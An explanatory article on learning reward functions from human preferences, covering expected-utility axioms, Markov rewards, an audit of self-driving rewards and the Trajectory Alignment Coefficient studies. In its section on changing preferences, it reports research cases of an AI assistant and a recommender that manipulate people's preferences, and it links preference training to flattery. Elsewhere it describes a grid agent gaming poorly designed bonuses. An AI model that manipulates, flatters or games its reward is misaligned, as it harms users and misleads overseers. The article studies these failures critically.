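# Whether a reward function learned from sparse or incomplete preferences can be called complete and aligned

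## Reward functions, outcome distributions and three kinds of incompleteness

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a reward function from a person's judgements. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an automated agent takes. Typically the person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and repeats this some hundreds or thousands of times. The agent then trains to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots and racing cars, and developers of language models use it to bring a model's answers closer to what people want.

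Developers often call a reward function learned from a person's choices "aligned" with that person. But those choices cover only a few of the many situations an agent can meet, and the person may have no settled view about some of them. How much "aligned" can mean here depends on a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from reward.

### How a reward function ranks courses of events

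An agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some *state* (for a car: its position, its speed, what is around it) and takes an *action* (brake, steer, wait), which leads to the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour: it fixes, for every state, the probability of each action. One complete course of events from start to end is a *trajectory*. The reward function attaches a number to every step of the trajectory, and the sum of those numbers is the trajectory's *return*. Many systems give later rewards less weight by means of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

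G(trajectory) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ set to 1 the return is the plain sum, which suits a task with a natural end, such as a single drive.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car with only three possible trajectories. It can arrive safely, for a return of 10, stay parked, for a return of 0, or crash, for a return of −50. The reward function therefore ranks arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. The *stakeholder*, the person whose preferences the reward should express, presumably agrees with this ranking.

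Because roads are unpredictable, nobody can choose a trajectory directly. Choosing a policy means choosing an *outcome distribution*, or lottery, which is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. A reward function ranks lotteries by expected return, which is the sum of the trajectories' returns, each multiplied by that trajectory's probability. A trip with a 90% chance of arrival (return 10) and a 10% chance of a crash (return −50) has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, which has a return of 0.

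Few people would take a trip with a 10% chance of a crash. Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* pair these numbers with a stakeholder who prefers staying parked to the 90/10 trip, so the reward function ranks the three certain outcomes correctly but misplaces the gamble. The expected return is 0 when the chance of a crash is one in six, and at any lower chance this reward function favours setting out. For a stakeholder who would accept at most one crash in a thousand trips, the return of a crash would have to be −9,990, with the other two returns unchanged. The ranking "arrive, then parked, then crash" is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the return of a crash should be −50 or −9,990.

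Published reward functions contain mistakes of this sort. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the source of the comparison between a crash and a parked car, examined reward functions that researchers had written by hand for self-driving cars. The calculation was possible for nine of them. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never moves, so they have no break-even point: setting out scores higher even when a crash is certain. (One of the seven was built for a racing video game, so it is hardly fair to judge it by the standards of a real car.) The other two ranked the crash below the parked car, and their errors showed up only in the test with lotteries. Even the stricter of them rated driving as worthwhile at a crash rate 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver of 16 or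 17.

### Learning the numbers from comparisons

People can often easily say which of two clips is better, though hardly anyone can say offhand whether a crash is worth −50 or −9,990. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons in what has become the standard method for learning a reward function from preferences. Three processes run side by side. The agent acts and learns to increase its return under the current estimate of the reward. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network that estimates the reward is adjusted to fit all the answers so far. In the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and on the simulated robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement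 learning with the true reward.

Something has to connect a choice between clips with a pair of numbers, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a trajectory is the exponential of its return, the formula becomes

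P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. The difference between arriving and staying parked is 10, which gives a probability of about 0.99995, so the stakeholder would be expected to pick the parked car about once in 22,000 tries. Dividing all the returns by ten leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged but lowers the probability to 0.73. In this model, then, the returns represent which lotteries are better, and their scale also represents how consistently the person chooses.

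Fitting the reward means searching for the numbers that make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Training minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer, averaged over all comparisons. A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the loss if it is right and a lot if it is wrong. In the example above, the expected answer would add about 0.00005 to the sum before averaging, but if the stakeholder had chosen the parked car, that answer would have added about 10. When the person calls two clips equally good, each direction counts for half. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference between two clips is obvious.

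Bradley–Terry fitting is still the typical way to build a reward model for a language model, according to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). In that setting, the "trajectory" is a written response. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods in robotics and games follow the 2017 framework closely and add ways to learn from fewer answers or train the policy better.

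### Three things that go by the name of incompleteness

Suppose the stakeholder has said that arriving beats staying parked and that staying parked beats crashing, but nobody has asked her about the 90/10 trip. She may have a firm view of it that the data don't include. Such data are *sparse*. Asking her more questions would supply missing answers, but she can't be asked about everything. A thousand clips make 499,500 pairs, whereas the contractors of Christiano and colleagues made several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task, and the number of possible lotteries has no limit. Some answers follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but most do not. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that people use reward models to compare responses beyond the training data, so whatever number the fitted model produces takes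 the place of the missing answer.

Another kind of incompleteness arises when a person is asked to compare two options and cannot. Decision theorists call an ordering *complete* if, for any two options, one is better or the two are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, but who does not find the two equally bad. This is *incomparability*, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from indifference, the judgement that two options are equally good. Slightly improving one option shows the difference. Suppose one route saves the passenger ten minutes and another spares a cyclist a fright. If the stakeholder finds the routes equally good, saving one more minute should make her prefer the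 faster route. If she cannot compare them, she may well remain unable to do so after the extra minute is added.

The boundary between an unasked question and an unanswerable one is less sharp than this suggests. The encyclopedia allows for gaps in preferences that reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close. A stakeholder who hesitates between two routes may only need another minute to think, but her hesitation looks the same whichever kind of gap she has.

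The usual ways of collecting data add to the problem by hiding incomparability. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable but left those pairs out of the database, which made them indistinguishable from pairs nobody had been asked about. Annotators for language models usually can't mark a pair as incomparable at all. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, observe that annotators must pick one of two answers, and that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Her choices then appear irrational to a learning system. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an even split of answers fits best when the two returns are equal, so if her answers split evenly, the system learns that the options are equally good, though she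 never said so. Incomparability therefore becomes missing data if the pair is dropped or noise if a choice is forced, and the finished dataset does not show that either has happened.

The remaining gap lies in the reward function itself, which may be unable to express something the stakeholder cares about. Knox, Allievi and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress and leaves out the passenger's experience. Such a reward gives a smooth ride and a violently jerky one the same value if both cover the same distance. No weight on distance can capture the stakeholder's preference for the smooth ride, however often she states it. Research on reward learning often assumes that the features are sufficient, sometimes explicitly. Muslimani and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote to their 2026 study, in which practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated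 lunar lander. The assumption is reasonable for a well-known test problem, but it would need to be justified for driving on public roads.

Adding features does not always help, because the form of the reward function can be the obstacle. Most reward functions are *Markov*, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on that step, not on earlier ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that for some orderings of behaviours or trajectories, no Markov reward exists. For example, a stakeholder may not mind one use of the horn per trip but strongly mind two. If the state keeps no record of earlier honks, every honk must receive the same penalty. The first should receive none, so the second receives none either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites a 2024 result about another restricted form, reward models that are weighted sums of features. Even after optimal training,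 such a model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

### A complete ordering and a complete alignment

None of these gaps is visible in the learned reward function. It assigns a number to every trajectory it can take as input, so it ranks any two lotteries over them or declares them tied. This ordering is complete in the decision theorist's sense no matter how many comparisons the function was trained on, even if there were none. Reversing the sign of every reward in the driving example would rank the crash highest, but the ordering would still be complete.

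*Complete alignment* is a different property. It means that the reward's ordering agrees with the stakeholder's on every pair of outcome distributions. The two properties can even conflict. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, including completeness, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave when an extra step comes before the events in question. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) infer from this that a reward cannot express a goal with incomparable options. If the stakeholder finds two options incomparable, the reward still compares them, so its ordering includes a judgment she does not hold.

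Current usage does not settle what someone may claim after fitting a reward to a finite set of comparisons made by a person who may have no preference at all between some outcomes. Muslimani, Du and colleagues call a reward function "human-aligned" if it ranks every pair in the dataset as the person did. If the dataset contains only the two comparisons "arriving beats parked" and "parked beats crashing", the reward with a crash at −50 and the reward with a crash at −9,990 are both human-aligned by this definition, although the car takes the 90/10 trip under the first and stays parked under the second. Five positions on the question are worth taking seriously.

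- An aligned reward reproduces the stakeholder's whole ordering, over all outcome distributions, including those nobody has looked at.
- Alignment can be claimed only for the comparisons tested, where a score such as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far the reward and the person agree.
- A few well-chosen comparisons are enough, provided that the reward has a known and sufficiently simple form.
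- Preference data always leave several rewards standing, however many comparisons the person makes, and those rewards may recommend different behaviour.
- Incomplete preferences have no single faithful reward, and it takes something like a set of reward functions to represent them.

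## The view that an aligned reward reproduces the stakeholder's whole ordering

Brad Knox, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, has stated the most demanding of the five positions. In his lecture slides, he calls a reward function *perfectly aligned* if it orders outcome distributions exactly as the stakeholder does, which is the same as complete alignment. The definition applies to the task the reward sets, not to the trained agent, so a car with a perfectly aligned reward could still drive badly because it learned poorly. Muslimani and colleagues trace the car example to a 2024 workshop paper by Knox and MacGlashan, and they point out that the paper's tests for misalignment give only a yes or a no.

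A weaker requirement would be that the best policy under the reward is also the best policy for the stakeholder. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, explain that this leaves the other policies unranked. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. An agent that is still learning follows suboptimal policies most of the time, and the ordering of those policies determines which changes count as improvements.

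Knox's definition also covers gambles, and every choice a car makes on a public road is a gamble. Covering them matters because a reward can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing correctly and still accept the 90/10 trip that the stakeholder rejects. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) make the general point in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Knowing that someone ranks x above y and y above z doesn't settle whether y is better than a coin toss between x and z, because the ranking carries no information about *how much* better each outcome is.

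### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number per outcome is enough to represent a person's ordering of all possible lotteries, provided their preferences satisfy four axioms.

*Completeness*, as before, means that no two lotteries are incomparable for her. *Transitivity* means that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C, which rules out cycles. *Continuity* means that, since she prefers arriving to staying parked and staying parked to crashing, she finds some mixture of arriving and crashing exactly as good as staying parked. *Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them she prefers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate it with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it shows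 heads, both options lead to the same place, and if it shows tails, she gets the lottery she chose. Her choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so she should choose as if it does.

When her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a *utility function* that assigns a number to each outcome so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Her preferences determine the numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

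The proof shows how to find these utilities. Arriving gets a utility of 1 and crashing gets 0. The utility of staying parked is the chance of arrival at which the stakeholder is indifferent between the gamble and the parked car. For the stakeholder who would accept at most one crash in a thousand trips, it is 0.999. The reward function's returns are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which on the same scale give staying parked a utility of (0 + 50) / (10 + 50), or about 0.833. So with three outcomes, the reward and the stakeholder differ only in this number, and correcting it would make the reward order every lottery over those outcomes as the stakeholder does.

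The axioms exclude some common engineering goals. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint, such as "maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit", can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the stakeholder wants the fastest route whose risk of a crash is at most one in a thousand. The motorway has a risk of two in a thousand and the back road has none, so she picks the back road. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the car leaves the garage. The plan "motorway, if we go" has an overall risk of one in a thousand, which is within her limit, and it is faster, so she switches to the motorway. No reward function ranks the options this way. To have a perfectly aligned reward, she would first have to replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each crash, which would be a different preference.

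People's actual choices also depart from the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of the person pursuing it, and that their results concern goals a person could express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps less in reward learning, where the person's choices are the data.

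### From whole trajectories to single steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a number to each complete trajectory, whereas a reward function assigns numbers to steps. One can always define a step's reward as the change in utility it causes. But as Bowling and colleagues observe, that change may depend on everything that happened earlier, so computing the reward would require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, requires a further assumption about what the stakeholder wants.

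Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh examine two candidate assumptions. The milder is *memorylessness*: when the stakeholder compares two possible futures from the same state, how the car got there makes no difference. This yields two numbers for each step, a reward and a positive multiplier that scales everything after the step, so the return need not be a plain sum of rewards. A trip can have a better first half and a better second half than another trip and still be worse overall, because the multipliers in its first half shrink the value of what follows. The stronger assumption, *additivity*, lets her judge each part of a trip separately from the rest. It sets every multiplier to 1, which makes the return the plain sum of rewards.

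Bowling and colleagues' condition, temporal γ-indifference, falls between these two. It requires that putting the same step in front of two lotteries multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. This is the fifth condition in their theorem about Markov rewards, and γ serves as the reward's discount factor. For example, if γ is 1 and two trips are equally likely, the stakeholder must not mind which of them begins with an extra minute at a red light.

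The discount factor is therefore part of what the stakeholder wants, although engineers often choose it to make learning easier. Suppose a reckless manoeuvre earns 20 points at once and leads to a crash that loses 50 points a hundred steps later. The undiscounted return is −30, well below that of a parked car. With γ = 0.99, the crash subtracts only about 18 points, so the return is slightly positive and the manoeuvre beats staying parked. Knox accordingly lists discounting among the sources of misalignment.

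Some tasks fail the extra condition. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, where any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

Whether a perfectly aligned reward exists depends on what the state records as well as on the stakeholder. Suppose a road has two stretches, and the stakeholder accepts a car keeping left on both or right on both, but not switching. If both acceptable policies are optimal, left and right must each be a best action on each stretch. Keeping left on the first stretch and right on the second is then also optimal, so the reward cannot rule out switching. Adding the car's starting side to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalize a switch.

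Abel and colleagues also checked whether such failures are rare. For each setting, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't carry over to driving, because the tasks were random rather than chosen by people. More usefully, the paper includes an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The paper also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters for anyone who wants to use one reward in many cities.

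Markov rewards are still the norm. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) notes that most reinforcement-learning algorithms require them, although researchers have developed alternatives such as temporal logic and rewards with several components.

### Rewards that count as the same

Since the definition compares orderings, two reward functions with different numbers can be equally well aligned. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ordering. Knox points out that adding the same number to every step's reward is safe only if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Suppose a successful drive takes 20 steps, while deciding to stay parked ends the episode after one. Subtracting 1 from each step's reward lowers the return of arriving from 10 to −10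 and the return of staying parked from 0 to −1, so staying parked now ranks above arriving.

Another safe change is *potential-based shaping*. Engineers often add rewards along the way because an agent that hears nothing until the end of a drive learns slowly. In this method they give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each step:

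r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. Let γ be 1, and let the garage have a potential of 2, the halfway point 6 and every end state 0. A drive that passes the halfway point collects (6 − 2) + (0 − 6) = −2 in extra rewards, whether it then arrives or crashes. The parked car goes straight from the garage to the end of the episode, for 0 − 2 = −2. All three returns therefore fall by 2, to 8 for arriving, −2 for staying parked and −52 for crashing. The 90/10 trip also falls by 2, from 4 to 2, and still ranks above staying parked, so shaping preserves the original ranking even where it is mistaken. The agent gets an encouraging 4 extra points for reaching the halfway point, but loses them later.

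The potentials in between cancel, so only the starting point matters. A car that sets out from the halfway point loses 6 instead of 2. If its arrival was worth 11 before, it is now worth 5, less than the 8 for the car from the garage, so the order of the two trips is reversed. Muslimani and colleagues prove the general result for trajectories without an end: shaping preserves the ordering of all outcome distributions if and only if they have the same distribution of start states. The theorems about step rewards determine the reward function up to a positive scale factor because they assume that the stakeholder also compares trajectories with different starting points and lengths. The number of reward functions that count as equivalent therefore depends on which comparisons the definition covers.

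Improvised bonuses have no such guarantee. Knox gives the example of an agent in a grid that gains a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, so it can collect more by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. If the bonuses came from potentials that rise towards the goal, with no discounting, each step back would subtract what the step forward had added.

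### An audit of published driving rewards

Even when the definition of alignment covers every lottery, a simple test can show that a reward is not perfectly aligned, because a single mismatch is enough. Knox and colleagues relied on this in their audit of driving rewards. From a review of 19 publications, they picked ten for close study and asked their authors for details missing from the papers. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns of a drive that crashes halfway and of a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine rewards ranked the crash higher.

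The reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019, one of the seven, shows how this can happen. According to Knox's slides, it gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, with small adjustments for overtaking and changing lanes. After eleven steps at top speed, the car has gained more points than it would lose in a collision, so if staying parked earns nothing, driving that long and then crashing scores higher than staying parked.

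To examine the two reward functions that passed, the audit turned to lotteries and calculated the *indifference point*. This is the chance of arrival p at which a reward function values setting out and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

In the driving example p is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this figure into kilometres per collision, a unit also used in road statistics. They take the number of successful trips per crash, p / (1 − p), add half a trip for the distance covered before the crash, and multiply by the length of a trip. If a trip is 10 km long, the example reward breaks even at 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per collision. If a crash instead has a return of −9,990, the break-even point is 9,995 km per collision.

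US law gives a rough idea of where American society's indifference point lies. Sober 16-year-olds may drive and drunk ones may not, so the acceptable collision rate should fall somewhere between the rates for those two groups. Knox and colleagues estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. Measured against this estimate, even the strictest of the nine reward functions was too lenient by a factor of 2,000, so a tenfold error in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

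The lenient rewards might help with training. If the penalty for crashes is too high, an unskilled driver correctly learns not to drive, and never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they object to solving it in the reward function, which describes the task and shouldn't change with the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or gradually raising the crash penalty to its true value during training.

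The audit covers a small sample of nine functions, all from research papers rather than from cars in service. Its calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Engineers also wrote the functions by hand, and all eight groups that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. But the tests use only the returns, so they apply equally to a reward function learned from comparisons.

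### Tests that can refute but not confirm

Failing such a test shows that a reward function is not perfectly aligned, but passing many does not show that it is. There are infinitely many lotteries, so a reward function that agrees with the stakeholder on a thousand of them may disagree on the next. A mismatch alone also doesn't show how serious the fault is, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. A reward function is imperfectly aligned whether it misorders two nearly equal routes or ranks a crash above a parked car. This is one reason to measure agreement by degrees, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does.

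If the stakeholder satisfies the axioms, the utilities of the outcomes determine the stakeholder's preferences among all lotteries, so nobody needs to check the lotteries one at a time. Finding those utilities takes one indifference point for three outcomes and 98 for a hundred. Real drives have far more possible trajectories, so a practical method must also assume that the reward has a simple form.

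*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) assumes that the return is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as the duration and cost of a trip. Each answer from the stakeholder then rules out some of the possible weights. The number of questions needed to bring the weights within a chosen tolerance grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and only logarithmically with the precision required. Under these assumptions, a finite interview can support a claim about infinitely many pairs, up to that tolerance.

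That claim depends on the assumptions, however, and they are universal statements themselves. No finite set of answers can establish that the stakeholder satisfies independence for every triple of lotteries, or that nothing outside the measured quantities matters to her. A mistaken answer can also permanently rule out the correct weights in a method of this kind. "Perfectly aligned" is therefore best read as a standard that a reward function can be shown to miss. Anyone who claims that a reward meets it relies on assumptions about the stakeholder and the form of the reward, and should be able to name them.

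### When the stakeholder's ordering changes

Knox's slides assume that the stakeholder has a complete ordering for the reward function to match. Some people have gaps in their preferences, and decision theorists have versions of the axioms that drop completeness to allow for this. A stakeholder with no gaps can still change her mind, and the system itself may cause the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her new one. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than reminding her of them.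 Alice would then end up content with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard reinforcement learning model to analyse such cases. In their version, the agent's actions can affect the person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

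Carroll and colleagues' simplest case concerns Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted, he rates each further dose at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Using only Bob's original ratings avoids this, but if he already believed in conspiracies, the same rule would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to have doubts. They call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new data at intervals may not fix it, since a person who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

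They compare eight ways of deciding which evaluations should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Weakness according to Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person pays if the new self is easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced carry no weight |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, and the later self may be miserable |
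| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help them develop further, and influence can still pay |
| The person at each moment, using only policies that leave this natural development unchanged | Often only doing nothing remains |
| The person at each moment, with the future ignored | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay, and the system becomes less capable |
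| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| Every possible version, none of which may fare worse than if the system did nothing | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

Standard training of language models on human comparisons comes closest to the second row, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain flattery in such models, since a response that wins over the annotator scores well regardless of how it does so.

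These are all toy cases with invented numbers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They also show that the definition of perfect alignment omits the date of the stakeholder's preferences. Suppose she accepts one crash in a thousand trips in March and, after six months in a fast car, one in five hundred. A return of −9,990 for a crash matches her ordering in March, and −4,990 matches it in September. Adding her state of mind to the description of each trajectory would let her express in March how she feels about becoming bolder. But she may rank those same trajectories differently in September, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that enlarging the state does not settle which ranking should govern. Dating the claim ("aligned with her preferences as of March") makes it precise again, but the definition does not help the developer decide whether the car should still follow those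 preferences in September.

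## The view that alignment can be claimed only for the comparisons tested

Knox's definition would require checking a reward function on every pair of lotteries, which nobody can do. A practitioner deciding whether a reward function is good enough to train with may therefore prefer to claim only that it agrees with a particular person, to a particular degree, on the comparisons tested. Muslimani and colleagues take this approach, defining alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves a person's preferences and measuring it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC).

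The coefficient can be computed without knowing the true reward. Several earlier measures compare a candidate reward with one known to be correct, which a developer rarely has. The usual alternative is to train an agent on the candidate and watch how it behaves, but that takes a lot of computation, and the developer may overfit the reward to one learning algorithm.

### How to compute the coefficient

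The stakeholder compares some pairs of trajectories or lotteries. For each pair, the developer calculates the two expected returns, using the discount factor that the agent will train with, and notes which is higher. The coefficient measures how well these results match her answers:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of *concordant* pairs, which the reward and the stakeholder rank in the same order, and Q is the number of *discordant* pairs, which they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only in the reward, and Y₀ those tied only in her answers. A pair tied in both doesn't enter the formula. Without ties, the score is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b, a measure of correlation between two rankings.

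Suppose she ranks ten pairs, and the reward agrees on eight, disagrees on one and gives the two options in the last pair equal returns. The numerator is 8 − 1 = 7 and the denominator is √(10 × 9), or about 9.49, so the score is about 0.74. The score would have been 0.8 if the reward had ranked the tied pair correctly, and 0.6 if it had ranked the pair wrongly.

The four options in the driving example (arriving, staying parked, crashing and the 90/10 trip) form six pairs. With a crash at −50, the reward ranks five pairs correctly and puts the 90/10 trip and staying parked in the wrong order. Its score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

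The stakeholder doesn't have to provide a full ranking. If she compares two drives with a third but never with each other, the formula uses only the two pairs she judged. A reward function that gets one right and the other wrong scores 0.

Muslimani and colleagues assume that her answers are transitive. A reward gives each option a number, so its ranking can't be circular. If she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, even the best possible reward would match only two of her three answers and score 1/3. The low score would reflect her answers, not a fault in the reward. In a partial ranking, such a circle can go unnoticed because she was never asked to compare the pair that would reveal it.

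The formula can't represent incomparability. Suppose the stakeholder can't compare the two options in an eleventh pair, but the reward function ranks them. If the developer records a tie, the score drops from 0.74 to 0.70. If the developer leaves the pair out, the score stays at 0.74. In either case, the score alone doesn't show that the reward function has ranked two options the stakeholder finds incomparable.

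### Two small studies with practitioners

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. All 11 participants had experience with reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, set in a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

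Participants first studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They then chose between two reward functions, four times under each of three conditions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each function's TAC, and 95% when they saw the TAC and a chart of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding when they had the TAC.

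These percentages come from 44 choices per condition, and the test favoured the score. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, rather than having a human expert rank them, and judged the trained agents by the same measure. Most of the choices were also between a mediocre reward and a useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with roughly 30 to 52 for the better reward and 96 for the best possible policy. The study is therefore good evidence that the score helps people avoid very bad rewards, but weak evidence that it can identify the better of two good ones.

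The 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues was harder and used real human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander and chose the better clip in each. Eleven practitioners then reviewed 15 of those pairs and set the eight weights of a reward function from scratch. All 11 could see the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw the TAC. The researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted landings on the pad over 125 test episodes.

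The average success rate was 0.20 for the five participants without the score and 0.63 for the six with it. The paper's p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same 11 results gives about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With groups this small, adding or removing one participant could change whether the difference is statistically significant.

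The individual results also show how loosely the score tracked success:

| TAC of the final weights | Participant saw TAC | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 0.99 |
| 0.76 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.73 | yes | 0.17 |
| 0.68 | no | 0.00 |
| 0.64 | no | 0.99 |
| 0.62 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | no | 0.00 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | no | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | no | 0.00 |

None of the three rewards with a coefficient below 0.6 produced any landings, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 produced a landing either every time or never. One likely reason is that the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Some of the 148 pairs showed two failures, and in those the researcher preferred a quick crash to a long hover before a crash. A reward can raise its coefficient by ranking these pairs as the researcher did, without making a landing any more likely.

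The reward function from the participant with a score of 0.73, by contrast, gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It describes the main goal well enough, but an agent that never happens to land gets no feedback on how to improve. So a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the reward function ranks outcomes badly.

### Training a reward function to maximize the score

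Participants in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues looked for a way to automate the work. TAC itself makes a poor training target because it counts pairs. A slight change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same and the learning program can't tell which way to adjust the weight. Their solution, *Soft-TAC*, replaces the count with a smooth function:

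Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y · tanh(α · ΔG)

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory, −1 if she preferred the second and 0 if she called them equal. ΔG is the return of the first minus the return of the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and α sets its steepness. As α grows, each correctly ordered pair contributes almost 1 and each incorrectly ordered pair almost −1, so the average approaches TAC if there are no ties. Training minimizes 1 − Soft-TAC.

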